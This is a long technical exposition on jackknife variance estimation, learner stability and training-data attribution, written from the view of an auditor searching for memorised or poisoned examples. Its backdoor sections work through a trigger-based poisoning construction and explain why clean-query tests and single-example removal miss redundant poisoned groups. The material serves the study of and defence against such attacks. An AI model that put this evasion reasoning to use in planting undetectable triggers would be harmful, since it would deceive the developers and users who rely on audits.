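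*Jackknife variance estimator for the sample median*, a set of course notes, works out the limit as $n$ grows. If the data have density $f$ at the true median, the variance of the sample median is about $1/(4nf^2)$. The gap between the two middle observations, multiplied by $n$, behaves like $W/f$, where $W$ is an exponential random variable with mean 1. The jackknife estimate is therefore about $W^2$ times the true variance. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) gives the mean of $W^2$ as 2 and its variance as 20.

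On average, then, the estimate is twice the true variance, in line with the theorem. But $W^2$ is below 1 with probability 63%, so most datasets give an estimate that is too low, and a minority of very high values pull up the average. The course notes simulate 10,000 samples of 50 observations. Intervals of 1.96 jackknife standard errors on either side of the sample median should contain the true median 95% of the time, but they contained it only 70% of the time. Reaching 95% required a multiplier of 15.33.

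The nearest-neighbour rule has the same defect. If the two examples closest to a query have labels $a$ and $b$, the jackknife estimate is $\big(\frac{n-1}{n}\big)^2 (a-b)^2$. At input 6 in the earlier table, $a = 8$ and $b = 5$, so the estimate is 5.76. When labels are pure noise, the estimate averages close to twice the true variance, as the Efron–Stein sum did. But the estimate from one dataset depends on only two labels, and it is zero whenever they are equal, even with a million examples.

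An auditor can therefore treat a single jackknife estimate as an upper bound on the variance only if the estimate is close to its own average. The theorem does not guarantee this. For the estimate to be close to its average, the measurement must depend slightly on many examples rather than heavily on one or two.

### Deleting more than one observation

Removing one observation can move the median only as far as the next value. *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) describes such changes as too local to capture the relevant variability. Removing many observations at once moves the median across many gaps between neighbouring values, so the irregularities in their sizes average out.

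The *delete-d jackknife* removes every possible set of $d$ observations in turn, averages the squared deviations of the results, and multiplies that average by $(n-d)/d$. With $d = 1$ this is the ordinary jackknife. Shao and Wu (1989), in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, proved that the required $d$ depends on how smooth the measurement is. For sufficiently smooth measurements, any fixed $d$ gives a consistent estimate. For the median and other quantiles, the estimate is consistent if $d$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$ while the number of observations left also grows. With 50,000 examples, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 224, so $d$ should be well above that.

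The obstacle is the number of sets. There are more than two million ways to remove 5 observations from 50, and Bose and Chaudhuri say that large datasets require a prohibitive amount of computation. Statisticians usually reduce the work by sampling some of the sets or by dividing the data into groups. *The V-fold jackknife* deletes one of $V$ groups at a time, which takes only $V$ retrainings. With $V$ fixed, the variance estimate does not converge to the true value, but the paper proves that confidence intervals can still have the right coverage if they allow for this. The proof requires the measurement to be close to an average of one contribution per observation, a condition that the median meets but the nearest-neighbour rule does not.

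Efron's alternative, the *bootstrap*, draws $n$ observations from the dataset with replacement, recomputes the measurement, and repeats this many times to see how much the results vary. Efron showed that the bootstrap variance is correct for the median in large samples. For the law schools, 1,000 resamples gave a standard error of 0.127, compared with 0.143 from the jackknife.

Both repairs estimate the total variance better than the ordinary jackknife, but their individual terms describe groups of examples rather than single examples. A bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the examples, and the delete-d jackknife omits hundreds. This does not matter to a statistician who wants only the total variance, but an auditor looking for one memorised or planted example would have to separate its effect from those of everything else in the group.

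### Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife

Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, went in the opposite direction and made the change smaller. If every observation has a weight of $1/n$, then leaving one out means setting its weight to zero. Jaeckel instead lowered the weight by a tiny amount and took the limit. The result is the derivative $D_i$ of the measurement with respect to the weight of observation $i$, and the variance estimate is

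$$\hat V_{IJ} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i^2.$$

To calculate the derivatives, we write the measurement as a function of the weights. The mean becomes $\sum_i w_i y_i / \sum_i w_i$, and its derivative at equal weights is $D_i = y_i - \bar y$. For the five labels, the estimate is 20/25 = 0.8, slightly below the jackknife's 1. The derivative also predicts the effect of removing each example. For the label 8, the prediction is $D_i/n = 3/5 = 0.6$, and the true leave-one-out effect is 0.75. The two differ because the other weights matter more as one weight approaches zero, and the difference disappears as $n$ grows.

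A model with a formula for $D_i$ needs no retraining. Statisticians call the derivative with respect to a training example's weight an influence function, and machine-learning researchers later adapted it to neural networks.

Jaeckel proved that the ordinary and infinitesimal jackknives converge to the same correct variance if the derivative exists and changes little between the true distribution and samples close to it. Peng, Mentch and Stefanski (2021), in *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, separate this into two approximations that must hold: the measurement is nearly linear in the weights, and its derivatives at the observed sample are close to those at the population. They warn that the second approximation can fail for an average of many models, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, because the average depends on the distribution through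 $n$ draws at once.

For measurements that jump, the infinitesimal jackknife is worse than the ordinary one. With an odd number of observations, a slight change in one weight leaves the same observation in the middle, so all the derivatives of the median are zero and so is the estimated variance. Similarly, the example (7, 8) remains the closest to the query 6 however small its weight, so the derivative of the prediction with respect to that weight is zero, although removing the example changes the prediction by 3.

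Small samples can cause problems even when the measurement is smooth. When Efron and Gong estimated the standard error of a correlation from 14 observations, the infinitesimal jackknife was severely biased downward. They preferred the ordinary jackknife to the infinitesimal one for anyone unwilling to run a bootstrap.

### Duplicates, sources and poisons

The theorem requires the inputs to be independent and identically distributed random variables. The inputs to the matrix algorithms in *Make the most of what you have* meet this requirement, but training data may not. The simplest violation is when the dataset contains copies of the same example.

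Suppose a crawler saved each of the five labels twice. The mean is still 5 and the dataset contains no new information, but the jackknife estimate falls from 1 to 0.44. With $k$ copies of every data point, the estimate is too low by a factor of about $k$. For the nearest-neighbour rule, two copies are enough to make the estimate zero at every query, because each copy masks the removal of the other. Duplication therefore changes the bias from upward to downward, and an auditor can no longer treat the estimate as an upper bound even on average.

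Removing both copies of a label together brings the estimate for the mean back to 1. More generally, the auditor has to find the units that are independent and delete everything that depends on each one. *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) does this for networks, where links to the same node are dependent. In the paper's model, every link is a function of independent random variables attached to nodes and pairs of nodes. Leaving out one node at a time, along with its links, restores the inequality at sample size $n-1$. For web pages, the corresponding unit might be a cluster of near-duplicates, an author or a whole site. The auditor has to guess which, and a few enormous sites may leave too few units for a useful estimate.

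Mixing sources violates the assumption of identical distributions. Suppose a developer always takes 50 examples from a source in which every label is 0 and 50 from one in which every label is 10. The mean label is 5 every time, so its variance is zero, but the jackknife estimates a variance of about 0.25. If the developer instead chose the source of each example by tossing a coin, 0.25 would be the correct variance. The correct variance therefore depends on how the developer would collect a second dataset, which nobody can tell from the first dataset alone. For a mean, at least, this error always makes the estimate too high. *Iterated Jackknives and Two-Sided Variance Inequalities* (2019) derives upper and lower variance bounds for functions of independent variables beyond the symmetric, identically distributed case.

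There is also a simpler way to drop the assumptions of symmetry and identical distributions. Instead of comparing the leave-one-out values with their own average, compare them with the measurement $Z$ on the full dataset. The differences are the leave-one-out effects $\Delta_i$, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i^2 = \sum_{i=1}^n \big(Z_{(i)} - Z_{(\cdot)}\big)^2 + n\big(Z - Z_{(\cdot)}\big)^2.$$

This is the sum in the removal form of the Efron–Stein inequality, so for independent examples and a deterministic learner it bounds the variance at sample size $n$ without correction. In the example with batches of 100, it includes the difference between the trained and untrained models, which the jackknife misses. It is looser than the jackknife when the measurement shifts steadily with sample size. Like the jackknife, it bounds the variance only on average, so it doesn't help with the median.

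A planted example is a harder case because it is not drawn from the population. Jaeckel found that one sample is not enough when each observation comes from its own distribution. The best available estimate of each distribution is then the single observation from it, so the analyst has to restrict the model further. An attacker has no reason to choose an example that satisfies those restrictions.

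Suppose an attacker replaces the label 8 with 1008. The mean becomes 205 and the jackknife variance estimate jumps from 1 to about 40,300. This estimate would be reasonable if the source produced such labels about a fifth of the time. But if the attacker would plant the same label in every dataset, that label adds nothing to the variance. If the other four labels are drawn from a source with variance 4, the true variance of the mean is only 0.64. The estimate is a valid upper bound but is too loose to be useful. If the attacker chooses the example after seeing the rest of the data, the inputs are no longer independent, and even the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

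The individual leave-one-out effects are still valid, because they describe the actual dataset and require no assumption about where it came from. Removing the planted label changes the mean by 200.75, regardless of who put it there. Each effect does depend on the rest of the dataset, though. The four honest labels had effects between −0.75 and +0.25 before the attack, but now have effects of about −50, because removing any of them gives the planted label more weight in the average.

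## Does a small variance bound rule out memorised or poisoned examples?

The sum of the squared leave-one-out effects limits how many of them can be large. For one measurement on one dataset, let $V = \sum_i \Delta_i^2$. If $k$ examples each have an effect larger than $\tau$, in either direction, they contribute more than $k\tau^2$ to the sum. Therefore

$$k < V/\tau^2.$$

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 examples and measures the probability that it answers one query correctly, and $V = 0.25$. Fewer than 25 examples can then have an effect above 0.1, and none can have an effect above 0.5. However, a single example could have an effect of exactly 0.5 if all the others had none. $V$ would be the same if every example had an effect of about 0.002.

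A large effect can also be hard to detect among many small ones. If 49,999 examples have an effect of 0.002 each, their squared effects add up to about 0.2. Adding one example with an effect of 0.2, a hundred times as large, only raises the sum to 0.24. To rule out every effect above $\tau$, an auditor needs a sum of at most $\tau^2$. A small variance doesn't guarantee this, because the sum can be much larger than the variance.

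The total is even less informative about groups of examples. Suppose an attacker plants 100 examples that each raise the probability of a wrong answer by 0.01, and the effects add up. Removing all of them lowers the probability by 1, but their squared effects sum to only 0.01. If the planted examples are so redundant that removing any one of them changes nothing, the sum is zero.

In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) prove a counting bound for *bagging*, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages their predictions. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, each subset contains half the data, and there are enough models, then at most about $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ examples can change the prediction at a given query by $\varepsilon$ or more. This is the bound above with $V = 1/4$, and it holds for any underlying learner and any dataset.

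Soloff and colleagues also describe a learner that satisfies this bound while memorising its whole training set. It predicts 1 if the query is one of its training inputs and 0 otherwise. After bagging, the prediction at a training input is 0.5, because half the subsets contain that input, and removing the example lowers it to 0. If all the inputs are different, each example has an effect of 0.5 at its own input and no effect at any other query. With 50,000 examples there are 50,000 large effects, but each occurs at a different query, so the total at any one query includes at most one of them.

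### Stability on new queries

Learning theorists call a learner *stable* if changing one training example has little effect on its output. They usually measure this effect by the change in loss on a query $z$. Let $\Delta_i(z)$ be the leave-one-out effect of example $i$ on that loss. The main definitions of stability differ in how they combine these effects across datasets and queries.

The table gives the definitions for a deterministic, symmetric learner. The expectations are over the dataset and a new query from the same source. In the last column, removing an example changes the loss by 1 in one case out of 10,000 and otherwise has no effect.

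| Notion of stability | Coefficient that must be small | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | $\beta_1 = \mathbb{E}\lvert\Delta_i(z)\rvert$ | 0.0001 |
| Mean-square | $\beta_2 = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i(z)^2]}$ | 0.01 |
| $L_q$, here with $q = 8$ | $\beta_q = (\mathbb{E}\lvert\Delta_i(z)\rvert^q)^{1/q}$ | 0.32 |
| Uniform | $\beta_u$, the largest $\lvert\Delta_i(z)\rvert$ over all datasets, examples and queries | 1 |

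The coefficients never decrease from one row to the next, so uniform stability is the strongest of the four conditions and hypothesis stability is the weakest. The first two are $L_q$ stability with $q = 1$ and $q = 2$, and a larger $q$ gives more weight to rare, large effects. *Error stability* is weaker still because it depends only on the change in the expected loss, so an improvement on some queries can cancel a deterioration on others.

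Mean-square stability determines the removal form of the Efron–Stein sum for the loss on a query, averaged over queries. Each of the $n$ examples contributes $\beta_2^2$, so the sum is $n\beta_2^2$.

Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári point out that an auditor can estimate error, hypothesis and mean-square stability from a finite sample. The auditor retrains without some of the examples and records how much the loss changes on queries outside the training set. Rare effects are easy to miss this way. In the table's example, an auditor who checked 1,000 independent cases would have a 90% chance of seeing no change, in which case they would estimate the first three coefficients as zero.

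Proving that a coefficient is small is harder than estimating it. Kim and Barber (*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, 2021) and Luo and Barber (*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, 2024) derive limits on what any test can establish about a learner by running it on limited data, if the test makes no assumptions about how the learner works.

Sampling cannot establish uniform stability, because the condition covers every possible dataset and query. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2013) shows that the condition is also too strict for many classifiers. Suppose a learner predicts one of two labels, with a loss of 0 if the label is correct and 1 if it is wrong. Changing one training example then changes the loss on a query by either 0 or 1, so if the uniform stability coefficient is below 1, the change is always 0. Replacing examples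 one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so such a learner must return the same classifier for all of them.

The condition is more useful when the loss can change gradually. Kutin and Niyogi cite Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof that the uniform coefficient of certain regularised learners, which penalise complicated solutions, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For random learners, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a common version of the definition, which averages the loss over the learner's randomness before comparing the two datasets.

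### Stability on the removed example

The $\beta$ coefficients with finite $q$ describe effects on new queries. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári define a second family for the effect of removing an example on the loss at that same example:

$$\gamma_q = \big(\mathbb{E}\lvert\Delta_i(z_i)\rvert^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

The $\beta$ coefficients thus average cross-influence over ordinary queries, and the $\gamma$ coefficients average self-influence over training examples. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (2023) calls stability in the $\gamma$ sense pointwise hypothesis stability when $q = 1$, and Soloff and colleagues use the term in-sample stability for a related condition.

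Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári needed the $\gamma$ coefficients to explain when the training error is a good estimate of the test error. They bound the difference between the expected training loss and the expected test loss by $\gamma_1 + \beta_1$, which follows in three steps:

1. Start with the loss on example $i$ under the full model. Removing the example from training changes this loss by $\gamma_1$ on average.
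2. The retrained model has never encountered example $i$, so its expected loss there is the same as on a new query.
3. Returning example $i$ to the training set changes the loss on a new query by $\beta_1$ on average.

The *leave-one-out error* is measured by testing each example on the model trained without it. This skips the first step, so the error can be accurate even when $\gamma_1$ is large.

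Kutin and Niyogi give an example in which the two families differ as much as possible, and Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári call it the short-range nearest-neighbour rule. If the training input closest to the query is within a tiny distance of it, the rule returns that input's label. Otherwise, it returns $+1$.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A random 30% of labels are $-1$ and the rest are $+1$, and the rule has a range of one millionth.

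The training error is zero, because every training input is at distance zero from itself. The test error is about 30%. The intervals around the 1,000 training inputs cover at most 0.2% of the line, so the rule outputs $+1$ almost everywhere and is wrong there whenever the true label is $-1$.

The rule is extremely stable on average over new queries. Removing an example can only affect queries within a millionth of its input, and a new query has at most a 2 in a million chance of being that close. So $\beta_1$ is at most 0.000002, and the Efron–Stein sum averaged over queries, $n\beta_2^2$, is at most 0.002.

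The effects on the training examples themselves are very different. The rule fits every training label, but if we remove an example labelled $-1$, it returns its default answer, $+1$, at that input unless another example labelled $-1$ is within range. The loss there then rises from 0 to 1, so the example's memorisation score is 1. An example labelled $+1$ has a score of 0, since the rule would return $+1$ without it. About 300 examples have a score of 1, so $\gamma_1$ is about 0.3 and $n\gamma_2^2$ is about 300.

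The contradiction remains as the dataset grows. If the range is $1/n^2$, the sum for new queries goes to zero, while the sum for the training examples grows in proportion to $n$.

Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári concede that this is a terrible learning algorithm, but note that the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule behaves similarly. Its training error is also zero, even when some labels are pure noise. Removing an example changes the prediction at a new query only if that example was the closest one, which happens with probability $1/n$. With 50,000 examples, $\beta_1$ is therefore at most 0.00002. The sum $n\beta_2^2$ may not shrink to zero as $n$ grows, but it is at most 1, even if the rule memorises thousands of labels.

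### Poison that ordinary queries miss

An attacker can exploit the same gap. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker adds training examples that carry a distinctive mark, or *trigger*, and a wrong label. The model learns to give the attacker's label to any input with the trigger and behaves normally on other inputs. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, observe that accuracy on training or validation data does not reveal such an attack, because the model has low error on both.

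They construct backdoors for linear classifiers, and a version with two coordinates shows how these work. Every clean input has the form $(u, 0)$, with $u$ between $-1$ and 1, and its label is the sign of $u$. The attacker takes some inputs with negative $u$, changes the second coordinate to 1 as a trigger, and labels them positive. The classifier

$$\text{sign}(u + 2v)$$

fits all the clean and poisoned examples, where $v$ is the second coordinate. On clean inputs $v$ is 0, so the prediction is always correct. On inputs with the trigger, $u + 2$ is always positive, so the prediction is positive whatever the true label.

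If the learner would have ignored the unused coordinate without the poison, the attack changes the loss by 1 on every triggered input with negative $u$. It has no effect on clean inputs, so an auditor who measured average test loss on any number of clean inputs would find an effect of zero.

In practice, the trigger might occasionally appear by chance. If one test query in a million contains it, the poison changes the average test loss by at most $10^{-6}$, which contributes at most $10^{-12}$ to a sum of squared effects. Mean-square stability squares the effect on each query before averaging, which gives at most $10^{-6}$, even though the squared effect on a triggered query is 1.

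This type of attack requires a model with spare capacity. Manoj and Blum define *memorisation capacity* as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a class of models can assign arbitrary labels while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data. They prove that a backdoor exists if this capacity is at least 1 for sets of inputs that carry a possible trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives the converse, that no attack can meet the same conditions for success if the capacity is zero.

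In Manoj and Blum's linear construction, the number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack depends on the complexity of the classifiers and the attacker's target success rate, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction can become negligible as the dataset grows.

An attacker also has a reason to target inputs that are rare among ordinary queries. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives bounds on a poisoned model's error for clean and triggered inputs. For a trigger of fixed size, the attack works best when the trigger shifts inputs in the direction where clean data thins out fastest. A $\beta$ coefficient gives the least weight to these shifted inputs.

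### Measuring each example on itself

One reply is that the auditor has chosen the wrong measurement and should test each example on itself. This needs no extra training, because the auditor can compute both the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ coefficients from the same models, retrained leaving out one example at a time.

This answers the objection for memorisation, because the self-effects would reveal all 300 or so memorised labels in the short-range rule. The counting bound still applies if $V$ is the sum of the squared self-effects, but this sum is no longer tied to the variance of any one measurement and can be as large as $n$ when the loss lies between 0 and 1.

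The average self-effect is even easier to obtain because, as Feldman showed, it can be calculated from the expected gap between training and test performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of this identity for replacing an example instead of removing it. This version is exact for any learner if the examples are independent draws from the same source. But as with $V$, the average is uninformative about individual examples. Even if no self-effect is negative, an average of 0.01 across 50,000 examples allows 1,000 of them to have a self-effect of 0.5.

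For some models, one fit is enough to compute every self-effect. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, use a formula for *kernel regression*, which predicts a label from the similarities between the query and the training inputs. Very wide neural networks behave almost like kernel regression if they train with small steps. Let $A_{ii}$ be the weight of example $i$'s own label in its fitted value. Then

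$$\text{error at } i \text{ without example } i = \frac{\text{error at } i \text{ with it}}{1 - A_{ii}}.$$

This formula has the same form as Cook's result for least squares. If the model fits its training data perfectly, both the numerator and the denominator are zero, and Bachmann and colleagues derived the limit for that case. They also applied the formula to standard image networks, retraining only the last layer on 10,000 images. For ResNet18, leave-one-out accuracy was 67.5% and test accuracy was 67.2%. For DenseNet161, the figures were 71.3% and 72.5%. This agreement supports using the formula for the average self-effect in such models, but the comparison does not test individual examples' scores in a network whose layers are all trained.

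Self-influence only partly addresses poisoning. Kutin and Niyogi prove that if putting a typical new example into the training set hardly changes the loss on that example, then replacing one training example with another usually has little effect on the average test loss. To see why, suppose two datasets differ in one position. Putting a query $z$ in that position makes them identical. This replacement hardly changes the loss on $z$ in either case, so the two original models must have had similar losses on $z$.

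Small self-effects therefore limit cross-influence, but only for queries like those that satisfy the condition, which in the theorem come from the same source as the training data. A query with a trigger doesn't come from that source, so the auditor can't conclude anything about it from the self-effects of ordinary examples.

The poisoned examples' own scores may not reveal the attack either. In the two-coordinate example, a single poisoned example has a memorisation score of 1, because the learner predicts its false label only when trained on it. If the attacker plants 100 such examples with the same trigger, any 99 are enough to teach the model the backdoor, so all 100 scores are zero, as are the leave-one-out effects on triggered queries. Removing the whole group would reveal the effect, but the auditor would first have to find the group.

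An audit is easier once someone has observed the unwanted behaviour. If a spam filter lets through a suspicious email, the auditor can measure the filter's output on that email and look for single training examples or groups whose removal changes it. Before then, the auditor has to guess which query would produce the behaviour.

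## What changes when training is random and depends on data order?

Suppose the auditor retrains the spam filter without one training email, and the filter's output on the suspicious email changes. The removed email may not be the cause, because retraining on identical data with a new seed also changes the output. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that traditional attribution methods ignore this *seed noise*.

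### The seed as one more input

The Efron–Stein inequality can handle a random learner because the inputs can be of different kinds, as long as they are independent. A developer normally picks the seed without looking at the data, so we can treat the seed as input number $n+1$. Let $Z'_R$ be the measurement after retraining on the same data with a fresh seed. The replacement form becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - Z'_i)^2\big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z - Z'_R)^2\big].$$

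The last term is the variance across seeds at fixed data, averaged over datasets. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.1 for every dataset, this term is 0.01, however many examples there are.

In the other $n$ terms, the seed has to stay the same when an example changes. Suppose the auditor instead uses a new seed $r'$ for each retraining. If the variance across seeds is $\sigma^2$ with or without the example, then

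$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S, r) - f(S^{\setminus i}, r'))^2\big] = \Delta_i^2 + 2\sigma^2.$$

Each squared difference now contains the noise of two runs. For 50,000 examples and $\sigma = 0.1$, this adds $50{,}000 \times 0.02 = 1{,}000$ to the sum in the removal form. If the measurement is a probability, its variance can't exceed 0.25, so a bound of 1,000 is useless. If removing each example really changed the measurement by 0.002, those effects would add only 0.2 to the sum.

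Using the same seed for both runs reduces the noise only if the runs stay similar. If their outputs have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the noise in each squared difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. When a small change early in training leads to a very different model, $\rho$ is close to zero and sharing the seed barely reduces the noise. The Efron–Stein inequality still holds, but nearly all of the bound is then excess caused by interactions between the examples and the seed.

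It is better to average over seeds before squaring. The total variance is exactly the average variance at fixed data plus the variance of the seed-averaged measurement. Applying the removal form to the seed-averaged measurement gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) \le \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] + \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}[\Delta_i^2],$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds. An average of $K$ runs on each side still leaves an excess of $2\sigma^2/K$ in each squared estimate. The auditor can eliminate this excess by estimating the effect twice, from separate sets of runs, and multiplying the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the product equals $\Delta_i^2$ on average.

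### Three ways to remove an example from an ordered run

When a learner processes its examples in order, the auditor has to decide what happens to the removed example's place in the sequence. There are three options:

- Skip its turn. The example's batch goes ahead without it, and the other batches don't change.
- Close up the sequence. Every later example moves forward by one place.
- Put another example in its place and leave the rest where they are.

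In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) leave the example out of the training step that would have used it, and call the resulting change the trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence. Their definition suits large language models, which often process each text only once. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) set the example's weight in the loss to zero, which leaves it out of every step that would have used it.

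Removing an example and closing the gap in the data order can change batches throughout the training run. If 50,000 examples are in batches of 500 and the auditor removes one from the first batch, the first example of each later batch moves into the batch before it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observe that such shifts can lead to very different models even with a fixed seed.

The three options can disagree even for the sample mean. For example, suppose a learner starts with a prediction of 0 and processes the labels 2, 6, 5, 8 and 4 in that order. At step $t$, it moves its prediction a fraction $1/t$ of the way towards the current label. After five steps the prediction is the mean, 5, and any other order would give the same result.

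If the learner skips the label 2 and leaves its step empty, its prediction is still 0 when it reaches the label 6. The prediction then moves halfway to 6, reaching 3, and ends at 4.6, so the effect of the label 2 is +0.4. If the later labels each move up one step instead, the learner computes the mean of the other four labels, 5.75, and the effect is −0.75. If a label of 5 replaces the 2, the mean is 5.6 and the effect is −0.6.

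| Label removed | Skip its turn | Close up | Put a 5 in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.40 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| 6 | +0.80 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| 5 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | +0.73 | +0.75 | +0.60 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Sum of squares | 1.44 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

For this learner, the effect of skipping a label is one fifth of the gap between the label and the prediction just before its turn. The effect therefore depends on the order of the labels, although the final prediction does not. If the label 2 came last, the effect of skipping it would be −0.75 instead of +0.4.

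The removal form of the Efron–Stein inequality applies to all three options. It compares $Z$ with any number computed from the other inputs, which now include the seed. Each option produces such a number as long as the substitute doesn't depend on the removed example, so each sum of squares, averaged over datasets, is at least the variance. If the substitute is a fresh draw from the same source, the replacement form also applies, and the auditor can halve the sum.

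If the source produces these five labels equally often, the average label is 5. Substituting a 5 for the removed label then gives the best possible guess of the measurement without that label, and so the tightest bound. Here the bound equals the variance of the mean, which is also 0.8.

The inequality doesn't determine which option an auditor should use to rank examples. The label 6 has the largest effect if the learner skips the example's turn, while 2 and 8 tie for the largest under the other two options. Closing up the sequence matches deleting a file and rerunning the training code, as a developer would. Skipping the turn changes less of the run, so it usually makes a comparison with a shared seed less noisy.

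Experimenters must also choose how long to train after removing data. In their small-network experiments, Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same however much data they removed. Otherwise, shorter training would have caused part of the measured effect.

### How many runs does it take to detect one effect?

Suppose the auditor trains $K$ models with an example and $K$ without it, using independent seeds, and compares the average measurements. The standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/K}$. For an effect of size $\Delta$ to equal four standard errors,

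$$K = \frac{32\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With a seed standard deviation of 0.1 and an effect of 0.01, $K$ is 3,200, so the auditor needs 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it. The runs on the full dataset can be reused for every example, but each example needs its own 3,200 runs without it, so testing 50,000 examples would take about 160 million runs.

The auditor uses a threshold of four standard errors because they are testing many examples at once. If none of the 50,000 examples had any effect and the errors were normally distributed, a threshold of two standard errors would flag about 2,300 of them, and a threshold of four would flag about three. Even with 3,200 runs on each side, an example whose true effect is exactly 0.01 has only a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold.

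The number of runs needed on each side, $K$, falls to 32 for an effect of 0.1 and rises to 320,000 for an effect of 0.001. If sharing a seed gave the paired runs a correlation of 0.9, it would divide all these numbers by ten.

Seed noise may also explain why some researchers concluded that influence functions cannot predict leave-one-out effects. Earlier comparisons with actual retraining often found correlations near zero, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute to using too few runs. When they averaged both the predicted and the retrained measurements over seeds, the correlation across removed examples approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the improvement came from averaging and not from matching the runs. This supports using such predictions for average effects, although a high correlation doesn't guarantee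 that the predicted effect sizes are right.

### Effects on the spread between runs

A training example can matter without changing the average over training runs. Suppose that without a certain example, every run produces a model that gives an unwanted answer with probability 0.1. With the example, nine runs out of ten produce a model that never gives this answer, and the tenth produces one that always does. The average probability is 0.1 in both cases, so the leave-one-out effect is zero. But a developer who includes the example and trains one model has a 10% chance of releasing a model that always gives the unwanted answer.

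To detect such cases, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the whole distribution of the measurement across seeds, with and without the example. They call the difference between the two distributions the example's *distributional influence*, and it depends on how one measures that difference:

- The difference in means is the usual leave-one-out effect.
- The change in variance shows whether removing the example makes the runs less alike or more alike.
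- The *Wasserstein distance* responds to changes in both the mean and the spread. For two equal groups of runs, one can calculate it by sorting the outputs in each group, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

In the example above, nine tenths of the paired runs differ by 0.1 and the rest by 0.9. The mean squared gap is therefore 0.09, and the Wasserstein distance is its square root, 0.3.

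They demonstrate the difference on a small regression problem with one input variable. Removing the training point $x_{30}$ moves the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other point. Removing $x_{31}$ shifts the average only modestly but makes the predictions vary much more between runs, and $x_{31}$ has the largest Wasserstein influence. An auditor who looked only at average effects would rank $x_{31}$ too low.

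They also compared the rankings for groups of examples. For each of two small neural networks, one predicting the strength of concrete and one recognising handwritten digits, they made 20 random subsets of the training data, each missing 10% of it, and trained 50 models on each subset. They then ranked the subsets twice, by how much the mean of the output changed and by how much its variance changed. The top tenths of the two rankings (two subsets each) overlapped by 8% on average for concrete and 11% for digits, about what chance would produce. The top tenths by mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% and 54%.

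Some of the disagreement about variance may be noise. For normally distributed outputs, a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, so changes in variance are hard to rank reliably. Of the methods that estimate these changes without retraining, only one that differentiates through the entire training run predicted them well in these settings.

### The effect on one particular model

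Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts: the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome, and the variance of the outcome across random seeds. A better prediction method can reduce the gap but not the variance. They conclude that we can use existing methods to answer questions about a learning algorithm but not about an individual model.

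They therefore fix the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that the learner is deterministic. The effect of example $i$ on the model with seed $r$ is then

$$\delta_i(r) = f(S, r) - f(S^{\setminus i}, r).$$

Averaging $\delta_i(r)$ over seeds gives the usual leave-one-out effect $\Delta_i$, so a method that predicts every single-model effect also predicts the average, but the average doesn't determine the single-model effects. If a training example raises a probability by 0.2 under half the seeds and lowers it by 0.2 under the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the probability by 0.2 in every model.

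The main difficulty is that a single-model effect may have little to do with the content of the removed example. If removing any example sends training down a different path, the retrained model is practically a new draw from the learner. With a seed standard deviation of 0.1, two independent draws typically differ by about 0.14, so an auditor would find effects of this size for thousands of harmless examples. These effects would be correct for that run but would do little to help the auditor find the cause of an unwanted behaviour.

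An experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggests that influence functions predict the average effect of removing data across training runs better than the effect on a single model. They trained ten image classifiers with different seeds on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they used influence functions to choose the 5,000 images whose removal should reduce validation loss most, then retrained it without them, using its original seed. They also chose a common set of 5,000 images by averaging the predictions over all ten classifiers. Both approaches improved average test accuracy, but removing the common set improved it more.

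If the single-model predictions had been perfect, a separate set for each classifier would have done at least as well on the validation loss. The result therefore shows that the predictions were inaccurate for individual models, but the single-model question may still have a useful answer. Averaging ten sets of scores would also have reduced other errors in the estimates.

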